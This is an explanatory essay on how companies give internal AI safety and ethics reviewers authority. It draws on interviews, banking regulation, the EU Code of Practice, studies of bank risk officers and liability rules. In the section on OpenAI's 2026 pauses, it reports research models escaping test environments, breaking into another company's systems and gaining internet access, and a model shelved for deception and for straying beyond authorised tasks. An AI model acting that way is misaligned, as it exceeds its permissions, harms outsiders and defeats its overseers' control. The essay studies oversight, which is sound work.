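The communication researcher Sanna Ali interviewed 25 employees of large technology companies, 21 of whom had worked on responsible AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023). Leaders had announced principles, but product teams decided what to release, so ethics staff had to persuade one team at a time. Some teams would not work with them. Others called them in shortly before a launch, when there was time for only a few fixes. When ethics staff asked for a delay, the manager in charge sometimes refused. Ali concluded that an ethics worker with no more authority than the product team "can simply be ignored".

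Persuasion probably also works worst with the teams that most need review. A team with a doubtful feature has more reason to avoid a reviewer than a team that expects a clean report. A reviewer who depends on goodwill also has to limit how often she objects. If Ruth's reviewer fights hard over the long sessions, the director may not invite her to the next meeting.

Most of Ali's interviewees had done this work themselves, and people tend to think their own work deserves more authority. Some of the managers who refused a delay may have had good reasons. But the interviewees made the fairly specific complaint that they could find a problem and still have no way to make anyone fix it.

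### The powers that supporters propose

The function's central power is a launch veto, and the usual objection is that it delays launches. Delaying a single feature often loses little of its benefit. If Ruth's company had held her feature for two weeks to survey people with very long sessions, it would have lost about 4% of the feature's benefit in the first year. Delay is a bigger problem when every change has to wait for review. A company that tests 1,000 changes a year and spends two working days reviewing each needs about nine full-time reviewers, and will still have a queue in busy months.

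Some companies in Ali's study dealt with this by having the product team fill in an impact assessment at the start. The ethics team then joined for the whole project only if the use was sensitive, such as bail or sentencing. Ali prefers this to late consultation, but warns that it can become box-ticking, where a team lists the steps it is willing to take and avoids the hard questions. Ruth's team could truthfully have answered "no" to every question about bail, weapons and children.

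Jonas Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that a delay can serve the company too. He notes that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example supports checking for errors that everyone notices at once. Investors would probably not notice a feature that slowly isolates a few thousand people, so the company's own interest is a weaker argument for delaying Ruth's launch.

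A veto is of little use if the reviewer's salary and promotion depend on the product director whose launch she blocks. Supporters therefore want her to report to someone outside the product organisation and to have access to the board. The board can overrule or replace the executives, but its outside members work part-time and get most of their information about the company from those executives.

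The function also needs a protected budget, which ordinarily means staff and computing power that a product executive cannot take away after an unwelcome finding. Hunter Walk's *Why Facebook’s Responsible A.I. Team Needs to Be Able to Lose Money* proposes a less usual kind of budget, a yearly allowance of revenue or engagement that the team may give up to make the product better for users, without having to justify each loss. Walk once led the consumer product team at YouTube. When Google asked YouTube to bring in more money, he took staff off a project to improve the comments, which were full of abuse, because the project did not help any of the company's main metrics.

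Suppose Ruth's reviewer may give up 1% of daily users over a year. Removing the feature would lose 1.2%, more than her allowance. Switching off the personal questions after the first hour of a session might lose only 0.1%, leaving her 0.9% for other problems. The allowance gives her a reason to look for fixes that lose few users, and lets her make them without arguing for each one. But if she has used it up by October, it cannot help her with a dangerous launch in November, so it could not replace a veto.

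Walk sees two problems with his idea. Other teams may try to recover the lost revenue in ways that do new harm, and builders may decide that responsibility now belongs to somebody else. He suggests that each product team might eventually have its own allowance and trade with the others, somewhat like companies trading carbon offsets. That would keep the builders involved, but it might also let the team with the most harmful product buy allowances from other teams instead of reducing the harm.

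Risk reviewers need their own access to data because the people building the product usually hold the evidence. Ruth's reviewer learned of the long sessions only because an analyst happened to mention them. With her own access to test results, she could have looked for them, and for users whose sessions had grown longer week after week. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that deeper technical access makes a check more reliable but creates a security risk. They suggest tiers of access, time limits and closed environments where reviewers can study material but not remove it. Users' private conversations with a chatbot need at least that level of protection.

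Finally, supporters want risk staff to have pay that does not depend on the product's growth. In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, adopted the principle that banks should pay risk staff independently of the business areas they oversee. Technology companies pay partly in shares, so complete independence is unlikely, but shares tie a reviewer's pay only weakly to a single launch. If a reviewer holds $200,000 in shares and a feature adds 0.1% to the company's value, approving it earns her $200. A bonus for helping the product team meet its launch date would tempt her much more.

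Separate pay can also make a reviewer too cautious. If she gets the blame when an approved feature hurts someone and no credit when it helps people, it is safest for her to reject features. A company can limit this by agreeing in advance on how much harm is too much.

### Three lines of defence

Banks and many other companies divide this work into three lines of defence. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the model to AI developers. The last column of the table below adds a task for each line at Ruth's company.

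| Line | Who belongs to it | A typical task | At Ruth's company |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Managers of products and research, up to the executive in charge | Identify risks and reduce them, for example by retraining a model on selected data | The product director sets a guardrail metric for very long sessions before the test |
| Second | Risk, legal and compliance staff, under a chief risk officer | Advise the first line and challenge its methods | The reviewer examines the guardrail and asks for a survey of heavy users |
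| Third | Internal audit, under a chief audit executive | Check the work of both other lines and report to the board | An auditor compares past warnings with what the company then shipped |

Under this model, the product director owns the risk even after a specialist has looked at it, which addresses Walk's worry about builders who leave safety to others. Schuett also advises against splitting that responsibility between two executives, since each may then rely on the other.

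However, the model does not give the second line a launch veto. Schuett counts lawyers as second line only if they lack the power to decide. This makes sense, because a reviewer who approves every launch soon becomes the person everyone blames for it. A company that wants both a veto and responsible builders could let the reviewer stop a launch without treating her silence as approval. The director would still have to show that the feature was safe enough.

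In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal auditors, 75% said their organisation followed the three lines model. Schuett found no good studies of whether it reduces harm, and he lists several ways it can go wrong. The second line may be too close to the people chasing profit, or know too little to challenge them. It may not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. Having three lines can also make everyone feel safe while each line relies on the others.

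Internal audit is supposed to catch these failures. In his later article, Schuett uses the term for a permanent team that is independent of management and reports to the board, not for every audit a company conducts in-house. When the chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, the chief audit executive advises it on how far to trust that estimate.

This makes auditors useful for preventing box-ticking. Several AI developers have promised to pause development or release if their safeguards are inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause is expensive, so the people who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. Schuett wants auditors to sit in on the meetings, interview staff and read the documents to check whether the judgement was genuine. He also thinks they could receive reports from employees who are afraid to go to their managers.

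Schuett accepts that senior managers can capture an audit team informally, and that few people know both auditing and AI. Critics say internal audit often steps in too late in other industries, and it probably would in AI as well. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would miss two or three releases. They suggest auditing some things more often than others, because tests of a model's abilities go out of date quickly, while the rules on who may approve or override a release change slowly. An auditor can examine those rules once a year without holding up any launch.

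### Effective challenge in banking

US bank regulators developed a more precise idea of what a reviewer needs. Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default, and a bad model can cost them a lot of money. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued jointly with another regulator, had "effective challenge" as its guiding principle, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get the bank to make changes. Effective challenge depended on "a combination of incentives, competence, and influence".

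The people who check a model should generally not be involved in developing or using it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. The regulators also judged the quality of the checking partly by what the bank did about the problems the checkers found. By that standard, Ruth's reviewer did not provide an effective challenge. She apparently had the competence, since she identified the right problem, and the incentives, since she had no reason to overlook it, but she lacked the influence.

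The regulators replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and lists its requirements as expertise, independence, and the standing and influence to bring about change. The wording on influence is, if anything, clearer than before. But the new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

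The regulators now say that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk staff, so a new reporting line is not enough by itself. They also allow a bank with an urgent need to use a model before validation is complete, provided that it considers safeguards such as limits on use or closer monitoring. A chatbot company could similarly limit a disputed feature to 5% of users until the reviewer has finished, which would remove much of the drawback of waiting.

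The guidance has never applied to cases like Ruth's. It is meant to protect banks from bad decisions and financial losses, not to protect a product's users. The 2026 version also excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, though KPMG (2026) notes that the regulators plan to ask for information on both. The three conditions are still a useful test of a reviewer's position in any industry.

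### What the EU's Code of Practice adds

The EU has gone further by writing such roles into rules for AI developers. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it regards as a source of "systemic risk". In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that providers can follow to meet their duties under the Act. The chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

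Commitment 8 of the chapter resembles the three lines model. A company can meet the commitment's terms on responsibility by assigning four roles. A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees systemic risk. The executives who run research and products own the risk their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not run research or products. A chief audit executive or someone similar tells the board whether the system works, with help from an internal audit team or its equivalent. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements.

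Signatories must also give these people suitable staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code's examples of this include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and enough independence for an unbiased assessment. The Code also lists anonymous surveys that show whether staff feel able to raise concerns, and a commitment not to retaliate against people who report risks to the authorities. These are only examples, so a company could comply without adopting them all.

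The terms on responsibility do not give the chief risk officer a veto. The company as a whole promises to proceed with a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. It must explain to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable and how it decided to go ahead. If an executive overrode the risk officer, the company would therefore have to explain that decision, although it still sets and applies its own criteria.

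The Code is voluntary. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first 26 signatories, while Meta refused to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Meta must still comply with the Act. The European Commission has said that, for signatories, it will focus on whether they keep to the Code. The AI Office gained its powers to investigate and enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) considers it hard to predict how the office will use them.

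The chapter probably wouldn't cover Ruth's feature. The chairs describe systemic risk as specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker chatbot could ask how yesterday's job interview went. The Code is a useful template for companies with weaker models, but it gives Ruth's reviewer no new power.

### A launch rule with numbers

A veto also needs a standard, or each decision will depend on who argues better. Suppose Ruth's team tests another feature, which raises daily use by 1%. The company measures harm by minutes of use after midnight and allows no feature to raise them by more than 0.5%. The estimated rise in those minutes is 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2% to 0.8%.

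If the rule is to ship when the estimate is below the limit, the company ships the feature, because 0.3% is less than 0.5%. With the same data, it holds the feature back if the whole interval must be below the limit, because the upper bound is 0.8%. If the company knew nothing about such features beforehand, it could estimate about a 22% chance that the true rise exceeds the limit.

The 1% gain doesn't affect the decision under either rule. A director who weighed it informally could argue that 1% more use is worth 0.3% more late-night use, and would ship unless he thought late-night use was more than three times as important as total use. A fixed limit prevents him from making that judgement.

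The next table shows how often a feature would ship under each rule, depending on the feature's true effect, if every test were as precise as this one.

| True rise in late-night use | Ships if the estimate is below 0.5% | Ships if the upper bound is below 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.5% | 50% |
| 0.3% | 78% | 12% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 0.8% | 12% | 0.1% |

The estimate rule lets through half of the features that are exactly at the limit. A determined team could also repeat the test, and two attempts would raise its chance of passing at least once to 75%. The upper-bound rule is much harder to pass, but it would block half of all harmless features, and Ruth could reasonably complain about that.

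The rule determines who has to produce the evidence. Under the estimate rule, uncertainty works in Ruth's favour, so her team has little reason to measure the harm precisely. The reviewer has to find better evidence, perhaps without the staff or data. Under the upper-bound rule, Ruth's team has to reduce the uncertainty by running a larger test if it wants to ship.

With about six times as many users, the interval would shrink to 0.2 points on either side of the estimate. If the estimate stayed at 0.3%, its upper bound would be right at the limit. Under the stricter rule, a test of that size would clear more than 99% of harmless features, but it would also expose six times as many people to a feature that may be bad for them.

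Spotify already applies the stricter rule to its guardrail metrics, and the same rule would work for harm to users. The Code's safety margin is based on similar reasoning, since it must allow for the limits of the company's own risk assessments.

Whoever sets the limit and picks the harm measure has more power than the reviewer who applies them. If the chief executive raises the limit from 0.5% to 1% after seeing the result, the upper bound of 0.8% passes without anyone formally overriding the veto. A company can make this harder by fixing the limit before the test and requiring the board to approve any change. Schuett notes that Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks required board approval for updates, and that OpenAI's 2023 equivalent let the board overrule senior management.

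A board may still lose to a chief executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly because they believed he had withheld important information. After an outcry among staff and the public, he returned and most of the directors left. At Meta, no internal committee could stop Mark Zuckerberg for long, because he controls a majority of the shareholder votes.

Supporters can concede this and still want the veto, because most launches, like that of Ruth's feature, never reach anyone more senior than a product director. If the chief executive alone could override the reviewer, and had to give the board written reasons for doing so, the director would have had to take the three-hour figure to the chief executive or fix the feature.

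## Whether internal safety teams reduce harm

The best quantitative evidence on whether strong risk departments work comes from banks. Listed US banks disclose who runs their risk department and what they pay their top executives, and share prices show how badly each bank did in a crisis. Technology companies publish little comparable data, so the evidence about them comes mostly from interviews, news reports about teams that companies dissolved, and a few cases in which a safety process stopped something.

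### Risk officers and bank losses in the financial crisis

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli 2012; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013) studied 72 large US bank holding companies that together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. It recorded six facts about each bank in each year from 1994 to 2009, using company filings.

| Component of the index | Average over all banks and years |
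|---|---|
| The bank has a chief risk officer | 80.6% of cases |
| The risk officer is an executive officer | 40.2% of cases |
| The risk officer is among the five best-paid executives | 20.5% of cases |
| The risk officer's pay, without shares and options, relative to the chief executive's total pay | 31.3% |
| An independent director on the risk committee has experience in finance | 30.7% of cases |
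| The risk committee meets more often than the average for all the banks | 43.9% of cases |

Banks must disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, so the researchers had to estimate the pay ratio in most cases. They combined the six measures by principal component analysis, which weights the measures so that their sum captures as much of their shared variation as possible. The researchers therefore did not have to decide for themselves how much a seat among the executives should count relative to an extra committee meeting.

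The main measure of losses, tail risk, is the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 13 days. It averaged 4.7% over the whole period. Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 10.6% lower tail risk, equivalent to an average fall of about 7.1% instead of 8%.

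A cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, so the officer could be a sign of caution rather than its cause. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this in how banks behaved after Russia's 1998 financial crisis. The banks with the worst losses in the crisis had weaker risk functions in the following years and did not strengthen them more than other banks did, which looks like a lasting difference in culture.

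To rule out permanent differences in culture, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself between 1995 and 2010. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk was 13.2% lower the next year. A new chief executive who cut risk and promoted the risk officer at the same time could still produce this pattern. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further tests that such changes do not explain the whole result, but they admit that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

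It is also unclear what the risk officers did to limit losses. Banks with a higher index seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but that link was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the disproportionately large holdings of the very largest banks.

Other studies have mixed results. Ellul and Yerramilli cite a 2009 study by Benjamin Keys and colleagues, which found that mortgage lenders had lower default rates where the risk manager received a larger share of the top executives' pay. Default rates are a closer measure of harm to customers, since a family that defaults can lose its home. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found in 2012 that banks did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive.

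The sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found in 2017 that banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new, complex derivatives that later caused trouble. They suggest that managers felt freer to take risks once someone else was responsible for policing those risks.

These findings may be consistent, because a bank can have a risk officer who has little power. In 1994 only 40% of the banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer. By 2008 all of them did, and that did not prevent the crisis. There is evidence that rank, pay and access to the board help, but little evidence that the job title helps by itself.

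A bank's risk officer also has an easier case to make than Ruth's reviewer, because the officer is asking executives to protect their own company from losses. The reviewer is asking a director to give up 1.2% of daily users to prevent suffering that may never cost the company anything.

### What ethics staff say about their position

Nobody has built such an index for technology companies, but interviews suggest that many ethics teams would score low on it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a paper by Sanna Ali and colleagues based on interviews with 25 technology workers, calls ethics staff "ethics entrepreneurs". They have no formal authority, so they have to push their agenda through influence and personal charisma. The paper describes the result as "decoupling", in which a company's ethics policies have little connection with what it does.

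Ali and colleagues blame frequent reorganisations, as well as the pressure to launch and to show measurable results. An ethics worker may spend a year winning a product team's trust and then find that the team no longer exists.

Individuals therefore carry much of the risk of raising a problem. If a product manager complains that an ethics worker is obstructive, the worker can't reply that objecting is her job, because the company never gave her that authority. The paper found that the risk may be greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds, even though protecting them is a stated aim of the field.

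These accounts are good evidence that ethics staff have little authority. They are much weaker evidence about harm to users, partly because ethics staff can't easily see which features engineers dropped after talking to them.

In their review of 161 studies, Deng and colleagues report that practitioners have become more aware of responsible AI, that the work has become more routine, and that companies use more guidelines and software tools for it. But organisational support remains uneven, and many people still lack the training to do the work well. The review could hardly have shown whether harm fell, because it included only studies of industry practitioners. Only three of those studies observed people in their workplaces, and only nine had any participants from Asia, so the review also provides little evidence about practice at Chinese companies. Deng and colleagues mainly ask researchers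 for longer studies that follow a safeguard through a real organisation.

### Teams that companies dissolved

A company can also remove a safety team altogether. Several did so between 2022 and 2024, according to news reports at the time.

| Company and date | What it did | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, September 2022 | Disbanded its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people | Other teams would continue the work |
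| Twitter, November 2022 | Dismissed nearly all of its machine-learning ethics team, along with about half of its staff | Elon Musk, the new owner, said the company was losing over $4 million a day |
| Microsoft, early 2023 | Dismissed the rest of its ethics and society team, which had about 30 members in 2020 | It had added responsible AI staff in a central office and in product teams |
| Meta, November 2023 | Split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of it to generative AI | The staff would be closer to the products |
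| OpenAI, May 2024 | Dissolved its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people | It would spread the work across its research groups |

The explanations from Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are somewhat plausible. A specialist who works inside a product team hears about a feature early, which addresses the complaint that builders consult ethics staff too late to change much. However, she may then report to the people whose launch she is supposed to question.

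A safety team can struggle to get resources even after its company has promised them. In 2023 OpenAI said it would give its superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said when he resigned that it had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Hardly anyone has measured what happened to users after companies cut these teams, though Twitter is a partial exception. Daniel Hickey and colleagues reported in 2025 that the weekly rate of hate speech on Twitter was about 50% higher in the months after Musk bought it than in the months before. But the increase began shortly before the purchase, and Musk also changed the rules and let banned accounts return. Dismissing the ethics team probably didn't cause the increase, because the team had mostly studied bias in Twitter's algorithms.

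In 2025, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and other risks. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch, according to internal documents that the broadcaster NPR obtained that May. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and people would still examine new and complex issues, but the documents suggested it was also considering automation for sensitive areas such as risks to young people.

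Automated review could be an improvement if the software is good at selecting which changes people should examine. Suppose that ten of 1,000 changes in a year are dangerous and that people have time to examine 100. If the software picks those 100 at random, they will see about one of the dangerous changes. If it picks nine of the ten, they may do better than staff who skim all 1,000. But the software depends on the product team's description of each change. Ruth would probably have described her feature as a change to conversational style, and nothing in that description would have prompted a check for three-hour sessions.

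### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

The best recent evidence for internal safety processes comes from OpenAI. In July 2026 one of its research models escaped an isolated test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the top level of hacking ability in its safety framework. A model at this level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). The framework called for stricter controls, and OpenAI halted the work on Astra that did not meet them.

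OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. The company said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Automated monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a monitoring alert was false.

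A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. It began after a research model gained limited access to the internet during training. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work. That is much longer than the 30 minutes in the August rule. Still, the monitoring caught the problem, and the company then gave up 11 days of work on its most valuable models.

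During that pause OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to a Reuters report on 28 September, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

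OpenAI has since set out a sequence of reviews in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞, a model moves from research to staff use to public release, and needs a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move.

| Stage | What OpenAI relies on | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolation and monitoring | Training without internet access, and a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order |
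| Use by staff | Alignment, filters and monitoring | Tests of whether the model evades restrictions and how easily people can monitor it |
| Public release | Alignment, filters and later investigation | More safety tests, a published report on the results and, for the most capable models, outside testing |

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", a full safety argument from evidence of the kind that the aviation and nuclear industries use, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration for now.

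These arrangements do not clearly give OpenAI's safety staff a veto. Under the company's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders may approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The new process may also involve the advisory group, and the board committee still oversees it. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI's leaders stopped these projects because they agreed with their safety staff, so it is still unknown what would happen if they disagreed.

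The stopped projects show that a company will sometimes let safety delay an important product, but they are weaker evidence that a safety team could have helped Ruth's users. OpenAI acted after its own model had broken into another company, and Constantin counts at least three escapes from test environments in the three weeks before the August announcement. A model that attacks outsiders or disobeys its operator is also bad for business, so executives have their own reasons to stop it. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI released because it did well in A/B tests, despite the doubts of in-house experts, is much closer to Ruth's case.

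### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped a commitment in its 2023 safety policy to pause training if a model's abilities outran its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors continued. The company argued that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it thought both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

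Critics saw this as the failure of the most important promise an AI company had made. In October Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed the change among several reasons to doubt what Anthropic stood for. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that the company can raise industry standards much more effectively if its models are among the best. He also pointed to safety measures that had cost Anthropic business, such as its strict filters against biological weapons.

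The argument about competitors is serious but hard to test. OpenAI's pauses show that a company can stop alone for two weeks and return to the front of the industry. Anthropic's old commitment could have required a stop of many months, which no leading developer has tried. But a company that makes its promise depend on its competitors also defeats the main purpose of promising in advance, which was to bind the company when stopping became expensive. The remaining protection depends on how well the company judges the risk.

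In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment to be low. Its reasons included that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from more plausible kinds of misalignment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training.

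METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That verdict is a problem for an internal risk function, because a check that might give a reassuring answer in either case provides little reassurance. The problem grows as models improve, since the agreement rested mainly on the models' limited ability. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

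METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November, drew on much more private data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models Anthropic had in July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

### What a stopped launch can show

The number of launches a safety team stops doesn't measure the harm it prevents, because nobody sees what a stopped product would have done. GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests for good behaviour, which is a sound reason to hold it back, but it never reached users, so nobody knows whether it would have deceived them.

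Suppose a company proposes 1,000 launches a year, of which 50 would do serious harm. A skilled reviewer stops 80% of the harmful launches and 10% of the harmless ones. A second reviewer stops the same number of launches, chosen at random.

| | Skilled reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Launches stopped | 135 | 135 |
| Harmful launches stopped | 40 | about 7 |
| Harmful launches released | 10 | about 43 |

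If the company publishes only the first row, the two reviewers look equally good. Even the skilled one stops more than two harmless launches for every harmful one, which helps explain why product teams resent such reviews. An excellent safety team might also stop very little, because engineers don't build what they know it will reject. Companies also choose which cases to discuss. A shelved model is good publicity, while a launch that went ahead over a reviewer's objection usually becomes public only through a lawsuit or a leak.

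A better record would include every objection reviewers raised and what happened afterwards. Suppose a company overrode its reviewers on 60 launches, and nine of those launches (15%) later caused serious harm, compared with ten of the 800 (about 1%) that the reviewers had approved. That would be good evidence that the reviewers could tell dangerous launches from safe ones. The gap might understate their skill, since executives probably override the weakest objections most often.

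A company could test whether safety review reduces harm by introducing it to product teams one at a time, in random order, and comparing outcomes for users of products with and without review, especially the heaviest users. Only a very large company would have enough serious incidents to compare.

This approach won't work for a model that might help to start a pandemic, because nobody can wait for the incidents to happen. For such a model, the company could test its safety team instead. One group of staff would prepare models with hidden faults, and the safety team would examine them alongside normal ones without knowing which were which. If the team missed half of the faulty models, its assurance about a new model would be much less reliable. This test would directly address METR's doubt about whether Anthropic's methods could detect a higher risk.

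Outsiders would need to see such results, but their access currently depends on what the companies allow. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate safety, but that the pilot programme appears much more restrictive. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. By contrast, Ellul and Yerramilli could compare 72 banks without permission because securities law had already required the banks to publish most of the data the study used.

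## When a safety programme lowers a company's liability

A safety team may save its company money in court even if nobody can show that it reduces harm. In some kinds of American case, judges and prosecutors consider what the company did to prevent the wrong, while in others jurors may hear about those efforts and still find against the company. The rules mostly concern compliance programmes, meaning the policies, staff, training and checks a company uses to try to prevent and detect breaches of law. These programmes overlap only partly with the work of Ruth's reviewer, who worried about a feature that was probably legal.

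### Three points off a criminal fine

Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2024), a federal judge starts with a base fine when sentencing a company for a crime. The base fine is the largest of three figures: what the company gained, the loss it knowingly or recklessly caused, and an amount from a table of offences. The judge then works out a culpability score for how blameworthy the company was. This score determines two multipliers, and the judge multiplies the base fine by each to get the bottom and top of the fine range.

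Every company starts with a score of 5. If it had an effective compliance programme at the time of the offence, the judge subtracts 3 points. With a base fine of $100 million, the ranges are as follows.

| Culpability score | Multipliers | Fine range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 2.0 to 4.0 | $200–400 million |
| 5 | 1.0 to 2.0 | $100–200 million |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $40–80 million |
| 0 or less | 0.05 to 0.2 | $5–20 million |

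The programme therefore lowers both ends of the range by 60%. A company can reach the bottom row by also reporting its own offence, cooperating and accepting responsibility, which together take off another 5 points. Judges may depart from the ranges, but they must calculate them first, and prosecutors use the same calculation when negotiating settlements.

To earn credit for its safety programme, a company must assess its risks, train its staff, check that they follow the rules, reward those who do and discipline those who don't, and let staff report problems without fear of retaliation. A written policy alone is not enough. The board must also understand the programme, and a senior executive must be responsible for it.

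The judge must refuse the credit if the company learned of the offence and unreasonably delayed reporting it. The company also generally loses the credit if a top executive took part in the offence, condoned it or was wilfully ignorant of it. The same rule applies to a senior manager of a unit with at least 200 employees where the offence took place, and to anyone in charge of the compliance programme. If the culprit was a less senior manager with substantial authority, the judge presumes that the programme was ineffective unless the company proves otherwise.

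The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2010 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual* (2010) added an exception that lets a company keep the credit despite a guilty executive. The company qualifies if its compliance chief reports directly to the board, the programme found the offence before outsiders did or were likely to, the company promptly told the authorities, and no one running the programme was involved. Supporters of strong risk functions want reviewers to have access to the board anyway, and under this exception that access can be worth tens of millions of dollars.

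According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022), federal courts sentenced 4,946 organisations in the fiscal years 1992 to 2021, and only 11 received credit for a compliance programme. Almost 90% had no programme. If that share holds for the whole group, about 510 organisations had some sort of programme, and about 2% of those received the credit.

Executives' involvement probably explains many of the refusals. The U.S. Sentencing Commission found that 58.3% of the organisations sentenced under the fine rules had their scores raised for taking part in or tolerating the crime. If a top executive is guilty at a company with 5,000 or more employees, the company gets 5 more points and usually loses the 3-point credit. It then faces a fine of $200–400 million, while a company with the same base fine, a programme that worked and innocent executives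 faces $40–80 million.

The Commission suggests that lacking an effective programme may contribute to prosecution. Its figures can't establish this, because they leave out companies that prosecutors never charged. Most of the offenders were small private firms, which seldom have compliance departments. A large company with a good programme will usually try to settle long before a judge calculates a score. Programmes may therefore still help defendants even though the credit is rare, but they have to help earlier, when prosecutors decide whether to bring charges.

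### What prosecutors look for

Federal prosecutors assess programmes using the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024). They consider whether a programme is well designed, has enough resources and power, and works in practice. They assess it as it was at the time of the offence and as it is when they decide on charges. A company can therefore help its case by improving its programme after the offence, but those improvements cannot earn it the sentencing credit.

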